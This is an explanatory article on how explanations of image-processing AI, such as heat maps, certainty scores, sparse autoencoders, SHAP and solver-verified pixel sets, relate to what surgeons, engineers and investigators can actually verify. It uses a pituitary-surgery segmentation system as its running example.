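# Explanations of image-processing AI in safety-critical systems, and what users can verify

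## Image-processing components and the explanations given for them

An image-processing component is the part of a system that turns camera or scanner images into an output that a person or machine acts on. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes one used in a London operating theatre in 2026, where surgeons were removing tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, through the nose with an endoscope. The endoscope's video went to a separate computer, where a deep network identified the sella, the bony seat of the gland. A second monitor showed the live video with the sella outlined. The sella is the safe way in, and the carotid arteries run close by on either side. The surgeon switched the outline on with a foot pedal shortly before opening the bone, and another pedal added a figure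 such as "Sella: 92%".

The team introduced the system as a training tool, not as decision support. Still, a surgeon looking at that monitor sees an outline and a percentage, and has little time to judge whether to trust either. When a car brakes automatically based on a camera frame, a driver who disagrees has even less time to override it, perhaps a second or two.

### What a deep network computes

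A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which each pixel holds a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image holds three such grids, for red, green and blue. The theatre video had 1920 by 1080 pixels, so each frame contained about 6.2 million numbers, and 24 frames arrived every second.

A deep network performs a long chain of simple calculations on those numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by settings called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule (commonly, replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. A training program sets the weights. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with an answer that people have supplied, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For the pituitary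 system, the answers were outlines that two neurosurgical residents drew on 2,157 video frames from 110 patients, and a senior surgeon checked some of them.

A network's output depends on its task. A network that sorts images gives every possible label a score, and the label with the highest score is the result. A segmentation network does this for each pixel, and software then outlines the region of pixels that share a label. A driving network may produce a planned path, which is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds, or a command to steer or brake.

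An engineer can print out every weight in an image classifier and still not find a rule in them. In a 2013 classifier described below, the last layer alone uses about 4.1 million weights to connect 4,096 numbers to 1,000 label scores. No single weight represents a rule such as "a pale bulge between two ridges is the sella", and each weight's effect on the output depends on the image and all the other weights. People call such a model a black box for this reason, even though anyone who has the file can read the weights. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* shows why this matters with the example of a model that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous, but does so because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. The model may miss the cancer when the mark is absent.

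### The kinds of explanation

Developers have designed several kinds of explanation to show beside an output. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed five of them to 47 neurosurgeons, all on the same still frame from a pituitary operation. The researchers drew the displays in graphics software with made-up values, so they illustrate the ideas but give no information about any real model.

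A heat map colours the pixels that mattered most to the output. On an X-ray that a model has labelled as cancer, the colour might cover the tumour, or it might cover a watermark in the corner, which would be a reason to distrust the label.

Some explanations show users similar examples from the training data. The surgeons saw two training images close to the current view, each with a similarity score. A related display gives only a number for how closely the scene matches the training images, and a low number is a warning that the model was not trained on scenes like this one. MIT News describes a different technique, which looks for the training image the model relied on most for a given prediction. That image may not be the one that looks most similar to a person, so resemblance alone does not show which image the model relied on.

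A certainty score is a single number, such as the 92% in the theatre. A certainty map shows certainty across the image. In the survey, the map was dark blue where certainty was high and yellow-green where it was low. Neither gives reasons, so they count as explanations only in the broad sense that Khan and colleagues use, which includes anything that helps a clinician understand an output's quality or mechanism.

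When a system works in stages, an intermediate result can serve as the explanation. For example, one network might outline the tissue layers and pockets of fluid in an eye scan, and a second might make a diagnosis from those outlines alone. A doctor can look at the outlines to see whether the diagnosis had a sound basis. In the pituitary system, the outline is the final output, so it explains nothing further. Finally, reasoning text is what a model writes before or while it acts. A driving model might write "slowing for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb" and then brake. The driver can see whether there is a pedestrian, but it is much harder to find out whether the text had any part in the braking.

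### How a heat map comes about

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model that hardly needs explaining, one that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A pixel with a large weight moves the score a lot, so the weights are the heat map. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but very close to any one image its score behaves almost as if it did:

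S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here, I is the image as a list of numbers, S is the score for the label in question, b is a constant, and w is the list of slopes ∂S/∂I at that image. The map is then made as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and note the score for the label, say 4.00.
2. Find the slope for each pixel. If raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 would lift the score to 4.03, its slope is about 0.03.
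3. Drop the minus signs. In a colour image, keep the largest of the pixel's three values.
4. Colour every pixel according to the number that remains.

Back-propagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, so the pixels don't have to be changed one by one.

The map shows only how very small changes to each pixel would affect the score. If the evidence for a label is so plentiful that the score has levelled off, a pixel can have a slope near zero even though blacking out the whole region around it would change the answer. Because step 3 discards the signs of the slopes, a pixel that counts against the label appears as bright as one that counts for it.

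Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, takes its slopes from further inside the network. The last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small pattern detector at every position) produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each with high values wherever some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how the label's score responds to each feature map, averages that response over all positions to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

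heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is a feature map and αₖ its weight. Take two maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they hold 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and lights up. A cell where they hold 0 and 4 gets −0.8 and stays dark.

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to produce a map specific to the label. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixel-level methods they compared gave nearly the same picture for either animal, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat when they computed the map for the cat label. But the map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. If it were stretched over a full frame of the theatre video, each cell would cover about 137 by 77 pixels, which does little to explain why an outline stops where it does. Segmentation also produces a score for every pixel, so there is no single score to explain. The engineer has to choose one, perhaps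 the sum of the sella scores inside the outline, and a different choice can give a different map.

### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

A heat map that highlights the tumour can look right without accurately reflecting how the model produced its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language software, but its distinction between fidelity and plausibility applies equally to images. Fidelity, which the paper calls faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) explicitly makes it depend on the user's knowledge and biases. The same work warns that a plausible explanation without fidelity can deceive a user about how the model behaves.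 Usefulness is a third property, which depends on whether the person makes fewer errors, works faster or gets better outcomes with the explanation than without it.

An explanation can be useful even if it has no fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. An explanation can also have perfect fidelity and be useless, as a printout of every weight would be to a surgeon.

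Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's fidelity just by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rely on different assumptions, and their results can vary between models and tasks, so measuring fidelity remains an open problem.

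A test meant to measure fidelity can also easily measure plausibility instead. One test in the Grad-CAM paper draws a box around the hottest region and compares it with the box that people drew around the object. Grad-CAM missed in 56.5% of images and the 2013 method in 61.1%. This is a fair test of how well a method locates objects, but as a test of fidelity it would fail in the cases where fidelity matters most. If the model had relied on a watermark, a map that correctly highlighted the watermark would count as a miss. Selvaraju and colleagues tested fidelity separately, and later researchers found that some heat-map methods largely ignore the model they are supposed to explain.

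Reasoning text is especially prone to this confusion. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce explanations that people find convincing, with no guarantee that they are faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has favoured convincing explanations over faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

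### Checking the answer and checking the reason

Verifying an output means checking whether the model's answer is right in the case at hand, while verifying an explanation means checking whether the stated reason produced the answer. The pituitary surgeon has good ways to check the output. At the point in the operation where the team used the outline, surgeons routinely consult image guidance, which relates their position to earlier scans, and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow in an artery. If the outline covers a spot where the probe picks up the carotid, the outline is wrong. No instrument in the room can check whether a heat map shows what the network computed. MIT News quotes the researcher Yilun Zhou on the circularity of checking an explanation, which requires comparing it with the model when the user does not know how the model works.

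An answer can be correct even when the model's reason for it is bad, as with the skin-lesion model, and it can be wrong even when the heat map explaining it is perfectly faithful. Some researchers go further and argue that explanations help people only to the extent that they make the answer easier to check.

### Scoring outlines and certainty

For outlines, the usual measure of being right is the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels inside the model's outline and B the set inside a reference outline, then

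Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars mean "number of pixels in" and A∩B is the overlap. Suppose the model marks 100 pixels, the reference has 80, and they share 72. The score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80, or 80%. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that do not touch score 0.

On patients held out from training, the pituitary model scored 86.4% for the sella and 21.8% for the carotid arteries. The carotid score is low mostly because the model found only 13.6% of the carotid pixels.

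People draw the reference outlines used to calculate Dice scores. *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared different people's outlines of the sella on 20 images. Consultants matched each other at 85.2% and trainees at 76.4%. A model scoring in the middle eighties is therefore near the point where the score can no longer distinguish its errors from disagreement among experts. Dice also does not reflect where an error lies. Twenty surplus pixels lower the score equally on harmless bone and on the carotid, though the same paper points out that marking too much is the more dangerous error, since a surgeon may then mistake an artery for part of the safe entry zone. Dice cannot be calculated during an operation, because nobody has drawn a reference outline.

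The certainty score is available to the surgeon during the operation. The theatre system calculated it by averaging the model's pixel probabilities over the region classified as sella, then smoothing the result over time. The average excluded any parts of the sella that the model had missed, so an outline could be much too small and still have a high percentage. Khan and colleagues state that the score indicates the model's confidence and does not directly measure accuracy.

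A certainty score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers over many cases. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets about 90 of them right. To measure miscalibration, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. If 80 of 100 predictions at 0.9 are right, and 60 of 100 at 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.05. Researchers commonly found overconfidence in the networks of that time, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image networks were both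 accurate and well calibrated. Even with perfect calibration, about ten of every 100 answers given at 90% confidence are wrong, and users can't tell from the score which ones.

### Who is checking, and with what

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) group the users of explanations by how much they know about AI. They describe engineers who deliver a ranking of influential variables and believe they have given the reasons, while decision-makers want to know whether the data are reliable in all operating conditions and how a feasible change would affect the prediction. In safety-critical work, users differ at least as much in the time and instruments they have as in their expertise.

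The operator, a surgeon or driver in the middle of the task, has seconds or minutes to verify an output. Seeing the same scene as the camera can be enough, sometimes with the help of an independent instrument like the Doppler probe. But the operator cannot rerun the network on an altered image to check the explanation, so they have to trust it or ignore it.

Before release, an engineer has weeks for testing, thousands of images with reference answers, and access to the network itself. Dice scores, calibration errors and fidelity tests come from this stage. The engineer can test an explanation's fidelity by erasing a region of an image, running the network again and comparing the outputs. The data do not yet include the patients or roads on which the system will fail.

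An investigator works after the event and usually knows the outcome, which makes it easier to establish that an output was wrong. Finding out why depends on what was kept. Khan and colleagues recorded the endoscope video, the overlays and the operating room, and version-controlled the model, so an investigator could in principle run a disputed frame through the same network again and apply the engineer's tests to it.

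## Why deep image networks resist explanation: mathematical results

To explain a network's output, an engineer can try to find intermediate values inside the network that represent things a person would recognise, or study how the output depends on the pixels, which heat maps try to summarise. Both are difficult because a single video frame has millions of values, and nothing in the training procedure favours cues that people have words for.

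### Units that respond to several things

Researchers call each intermediate number in a layer a unit, and its value for a given image its activation. The obvious way to find out what a unit stands for, looking for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common, fails for many units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes such units in CLIP, a widely used network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. These units activate for things as unrelated as cellphones and rulers.

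The common explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 patterns at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, which is good enough as long as any one image contains few of the concepts. As a result, a person inspecting the network can't assign a single meaning to the value of one unit.

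Some cues look odd even after researchers have separated them. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that classification in DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled images, relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond in the parts of a picture where the object is not. A person would be unlikely to mention such evidence when explaining how they recognised a rabbit. If the rabbit were sitting on grass, a heat map that accurately showed the detector's response would highlight the grass, and a viewer would probably conclude that the model had learned to recognise grass.

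### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations of one layer, rewrites them as a longer list in which almost everything is zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

z = σ(W(x − c)),  x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the list of activations, say 1,000 numbers, and z is the longer list, say 8,000. W, D and c are learned settings, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the difference between x and the rebuilt list x̂, plus a penalty for non-zero entries in z. Some versions instead keep only the 20 or 32 largest entries. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's pattern across the original units. This training does not change the image network.

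This separates some of the mixed units. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar its activating images are to one another. A unit that fires only for close-ups of koalas scores about 0.9. In the CLIP layers they examined, the best original unit scored 0.01. With one common type of autoencoder, the best new unit scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the length of z. When people were shown two sets of images and asked which was more focused on one thing, their answers agreed with the score on 79% of questions.

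The steering experiment by Pach and colleagues is better evidence because they changed the network and observed the effect. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and gets its visual input from CLIP. By fixing one autoencoder unit at a chosen value, they could insert that unit's concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing the language part of the model.

In early work on medical images, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of a network's performance on later tasks from only ten features, as reported in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. An average does not show which scans depended on the information that was lost.

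Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the features mean anything to a person. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three image networks and three sets of photographs. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations. To measure meaning, the researchers had a language model use captions of image patches to guess what made a feature fire, then predict the feature's activation on new patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of the shortfall may come from the captions, which lose visual detail. But other common measures of interpretability did not agree with this one or with each other, so it is unclear which to trust.

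In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) had something closer to a right answer to check against. They took bird photographs in which people had marked attributes such as breast pattern, and found the autoencoder features that best matched each attribute. Then they used an image generator to change one attribute, for example making a plain breast spotted, while keeping the bird, pose and background. A feature that encodes spots should switch on in the edited image.

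Every autoencoder matched the attributes much worse than a simple classifier trained with labels on the same CLIP activations. The activations therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders had isolated only part of it. With one popular design, a longer list of features matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edited pictures, which suggests that many of the matches were coincidental.

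Klotz and colleagues also found that the similarity score from the CLIP study, averaged over all units, barely changed when they replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one. Pach and colleagues had reported the best units rather than the average, so their finding still holds, but the score is a poor way to judge a whole autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and random features on CLIP by eye and found that some trained features were clearer than random ones, but many were not.

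Feature lists are also hard to reproduce. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that two runs on the same data, differing only in their random starting point, produced feature lists with a similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. It proposed a fix, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) showed that the fix had started every run from the same point, and that its advantage disappeared when the runs started from different points. The names given to features are uncertain too. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) points out that a name based on the images that activate a feature most strongly rests on correlation. It proposes feeding the network a blank white image, switching the feature on, and having a language model describe the result. *Into the Rabbit Hull* suggests that concepts in DINOv2 may be regions rather than single directions, in which case a list of directions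 would not represent them properly.

If a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for hospital watermarks, an engineer can still switch that feature off and see whether the diagnosis changes. Not finding such a feature is much weaker evidence about whether the network relies on watermarks, since another run might have found one.

### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Attribution methods give each pixel a number for its share in the output, without explaining what happens inside the network. A heat map can display these numbers. The 2013 slope map is one such method, but it has trouble when scores level off. Integrated Gradients and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) avoid this problem by comparing the image with a baseline, such as an all-black picture or a collection of training images.

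Integrated Gradients fades the baseline b into the image x and averages the slope along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ on the straight line from b to x)

where f is the output and j a pixel. One consequence is easy to miss. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets exactly 0, whatever the network does with it, because xⱼ − bⱼ is 0.

SHAP reveals the pixels of the image one at a time, in random order, with baseline values standing in for those still hidden. A pixel's attribution is the average jump in the output when its turn comes:

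Φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of pixels that leave out j, p is the number of pixels, and v(S) is the average output with only the pixels in S revealed. If the output is x₁ × x₂, and both pixels are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image, revealing the second pixel raises the output by 1. Each pixel is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 0.5. A real image has too many sets to evaluate them all, so software approximates the result by blocking out groups of pixels.

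Both methods have two properties that people have found reassuring. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − f(b)

If the baseline is a collection of images, f(b) is the average output over them. For example, if a model gives a scan a tumour score of 0.9 and the baseline 0.1, the pixels' attributions must add up to exactly 0.8. Linearity applies when the output is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). It requires each pixel's attribution to equal the one it would get from its own function alone.

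*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even when attributions add up in this way, users cannot safely read a positive number as "more of this would raise the score" or a zero as "the model ignores this". The paper cites a published analysis of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

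### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether slightly brightening one region of an image would raise or lower the score. Let z be the region's brightness, on a scale where the baseline is 0, the present image is 1, and higher values are possible. Consider three models:

- f(z) = z.
- g rises from 0 to 1.2 at z = 0.8, then falls with slope −1.
- h falls from 1 to 0.8 at z = 0.8, and from there on equals z.

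| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at baseline, z = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at z = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Output for the image, z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after brightening, z = 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. For g, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 1.5 over the first four fifths of the path from 0 to 1 and a slope of −1 over the last fifth, which gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. An engineer who sees only the attribution cannot tell f from g, even though brightening the region raises f and lowers g. The attribution for h is 0, although h behaves exactly like f around the image.

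Bilodeau and colleagues show that anyone can build such models to order. Choose any behaviour for one pixel near its present value, and any attribution. The construction goes like this:

1. Give the pixel a function of its own with the chosen behaviour inside a small window around its present value.
2. Continue that function outside the window with straight lines.
3. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is its function's value at the image minus the average value over the baseline. Tilting a line outside the window changes that average and leaves the window alone, so tilt it until the attribution comes out as chosen.
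4. Add functions for the other pixels. By linearity, they do not affect this pixel's attribution.

The argument holds only if part of the baseline lies outside the window. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel itself is nearly black. The network must also be able to represent functions made of straight pieces. Networks that replace negative sums with zero are such functions, so any reasonably large one qualifies.

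Suppose a rule reads the attribution and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness, and that it answers "falls" with probability q when the attribution is 1. It is then right about the rising model f with probability 1 − q and about the falling model g with probability q. Its worst success rate is therefore at most 1 − q on rising models and at most q on falling models. These two rates, which the paper calls specificity and sensitivity, add up to at most 1, and a coin toss achieves that total without looking at the model. The theorem holds for every complete and linear method and for any two local behaviours someone might want to tell apart.

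The plain slope does better here, since at z = 1 it is 1 for f and −1 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient (the list of slopes for all pixels) correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, and that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail to do so because they also depend on what the model does far away at the baseline. However, the gradient is unreliable for big changes, such as removing a watermark altogether.

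### Same probabilities, different gradients

Gradients have a problem of their own, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derived from the last step of an ordinary classifier. It affects both the 2013 slope map and Grad-CAM, since each starts from the raw score for a label. A step called softmax turns the raw scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

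pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Adding the same function r(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x)), and the factor cancels. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇sᵢ to ∇sᵢ + ∇r. If r is 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel, the slope map for every label will have a bright spot in that corner. The spot explains nothing about the probabilities, which are the same as before on every possible image.

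*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carried this out on VGG19, a standard image classifier. The altered network gave the same probabilities and badly distorted heat maps. When the heat maps started from the probabilities, they came out unchanged, and this is the natural reply to Srinivas and Fleuret. The logarithm of a probability has the gradient

∇log pᵢ = ∇sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇sⱼ

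Adding r contributes ∇r − Σⱼ pⱼ∇r, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

The fix works against this particular trick, and there is little reason not to use it, but it does not make gradients trustworthy in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the training loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the slope for a pixel by as much as 10. Two models with practically indistinguishable answers can therefore have very different maps. They also point out that when a model is highly confident, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so small accidents of training can outweigh it. This may be happening when a surgeon or radiologist sees "99%".

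Gradients often trace the outline of the object, which is surprising if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the network's raw score for a label is also a rough estimate of how typical an image is of that label. They trained an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 categories with an extra objective that improved this estimate. Its gradient maps became cleaner and better at identifying pixels the network could do without, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. An objective that worsened the estimate made the maps noisier. They conjecture that ordinary training has a milder effect of the same kind. If so, a clean map of a dog may reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look more than how it tells dogs from wolves. The map would then look plausible for reasons that have little to do with how faithfully it explains the network's decision.

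### From possible models to a trained one

The impossibility theorem covers every function a network could represent. Training produces one of these functions, and it has no particular tendency to produce ones like g, which reverse direction just before they reach the image in question. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on the attribution alone, but it does not show that SHAP misdescribes the pituitary model or any other model in use.

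Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments to see how trained networks behave. They used three standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects) and trained ten networks on each. For 20 test images, they picked ten pixels, varied each by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted how the output changed. On images, every method they tried was close to guessing, including the plain gradient. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the simpler methods sometimes did much better.

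This is a harsh test for a heat map, because people don't read heat maps pixel by pixel. A map that fails on single pixels might still be right about a region the size of a tumour. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments do not establish how often trained networks go wrong at that scale. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) examined whole rankings of pixels in normally trained image networks and found that the pixels with the largest slopes can be a very poor guide to what matters. The randomisation tests described later add to this evidence.

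*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found some evidence in SHAP's favour. It applied SHAP to the internal features of a language model and checked the attributions by switching features off in 100 sentences. SHAP values for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than values averaged over many sentences. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only active features. These results are compatible with a theorem about worst cases. SHAP also compares a feature's presence with its absence, so switching a feature off is closer to what it measures than changing the feature slightly.

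*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct later answer to the theorem. The paper represents what the user already knows as a class of functions the model might be. Seeing the model's prediction for one case narrows this class, and seeing an explanation narrows it again. The paper calls the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases. If the model could be any smooth function, a gradient rules out no such pattern, because one can always bend the function in a tiny neighbourhood of the case to get the required slope without changing the other predictions. This fits with the finding that gradients are right about small enough changes, because the neighbourhood in which they are right may be too small to contain any other image.

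The gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast the slopes can change. Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not when their depth is unrestricted. Günther and colleagues take this as support for their conjecture that explanations of single cases are consistently useful only if the model is already simple. They prove their results for tabular data and leave images to later work. They note that image networks trained to resist small disturbances often have more readable gradients, as one would expect from their result. They also say it would help to provide evidence that a heat map is stable around the image. An engineer could at least recompute the map for slightly altered copies of the image and discard it if it changes sharply.

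*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate, computer-checked result about rankings of features that tend to vary together, as neighbouring pixels do. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so no method can rank every feature faithfully and also give the same ranking each time a developer retrains the model. This matters to a hospital that approved a system partly because of its heat maps and then receives an update, though it hardly matters to a surgeon using one fixed version.

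### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues draw a practical lesson from their theorem: decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model until you know it. Take the question of whether a model responds to a watermark pixel. Say that a response means a change in output of more than ε = 0.01 when the pixel changes by up to δ = 0.05. Give the pixel random values in that range, run the model each time, and report a response if the output ever moves by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the pixel, the chance of catching a real response in n runs is

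1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that may act in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. At 24 runs a second, to match the theatre video, that would take about 14 minutes, which is feasible before release but not during an operation.

For a deep network, L may be large and is hard to establish. If it is 10 instead of 1, the single pixel needs about 57 runs, and the ten pixels together need too many to be practical. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an engineer can't examine every possible change to a whole region this way. A single run can show whether this diagnosis would change if a particular patch of plain background replaced the watermark, but the result covers only that patch. For questions about every change within a set limit, a solver can sometimes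 prove the answer without sampling.

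## Explanations proved by computer

A solver is a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions and can prove when none exist. Given a network and one image, it can prove that if certain pixels keep their values, no change to the others within a stated limit can alter the output. Those pixels are a kind of explanation that no heat map offers. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presented a system that finds such sets of pixels for image networks. The impossibility theorem for attribution methods does not apply to this system, because the solver examines the model across the whole permitted range of changes instead of drawing conclusions from one number per pixel.

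Call the fixed pixels A, the image x and the network's output f(x). A is a verified explanation if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every image x′ that matches x on A and differs from it by at most ε at each other pixel. The tolerance δ is for outputs that are quantities, such as a distance. For a label, the condition is simply that the label stays the same. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows each free pixel to move by about two and a half of the usual 255 steps.

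### Freeing pixels one at a time

The whole image always satisfies the definition, which is no help to anyone, so VeriX starts there and removes what it can.

1. Measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and order the pixels from least to most sensitive.
2. Take the next pixel and have the solver look for permitted values of this pixel, together with all those already freed, that would change the output.
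3. If the solver proves that there are none, free the pixel. Otherwise keep it fixed.
4. When every pixel has had its turn, the ones still fixed are the explanation.

Suppose an image has three pixels, a, b and c, all at 0.6. The model computes the score 4a + b + c − 2.5 and outputs "positive" if the score is above 0. This image scores 1.1. Each free pixel may change by up to 0.3. Pixels b and c have the smaller weights, so the method tries freeing them first.

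| Pixel tested | Pixels free to change | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | 0.8 | free it |
| b | b and c | 0.5 | free it |
| a | a, b and c | −0.7 | keep it fixed |

The explanation is {a}. Papers tend to call the freed pixels "irrelevant", which is a little misleading. Changing b and c can still lower the score from 1.1 to 0.5, but it can't change the answer while a stays at 0.6.

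The explanation also depends on the limit on how far each pixel may move. With a limit of 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.5 even with all three pixels free, so the explanation is empty. With a limit of 0.6, freeing b after c allows the score to fall to −0.1, so the explanation grows to {a, b}. Users therefore need to know the limit to understand what an explanation means.

The explanation can also depend on the order in which pixels are tested. If the score is changed to 2a + b + c − 1.7 and the limit stays at 0.3, starting with c and b gives {a} again, but starting with a gives {b, c}. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no pixel can leave the set without breaking the guarantee, though {b, c} is twice as large. The same model shows why VeriX tests each pixel together with those already freed. Any one of the three can change alone without altering the answer, but if all three change, the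 score can drop to −0.5. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two pixels may be harmless when changed separately but alter the answer when changed together.

Finding the smallest possible set is much harder than finding a minimal one, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes an efficient exact method for general deep networks as unlikely. So a pixel in a VeriX explanation is not necessarily indispensable, since checking the pixels in a different order might have left it out.

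### Inside a single check

In the three-pixel model the worst case is obvious, because lowering a pixel always lowers the score. In a deep network, lowering a pixel can raise or lower the score, depending on the other pixels, so solvers start by computing the range of values each unit can take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network with three inputs, two of them fixed at 1 and the third free to vary between 0 and 1. One unit in the middle then receives a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for one label and 46 to 55 for the other. These two ranges do not overlap, so no allowed value of the third input can change the answer.

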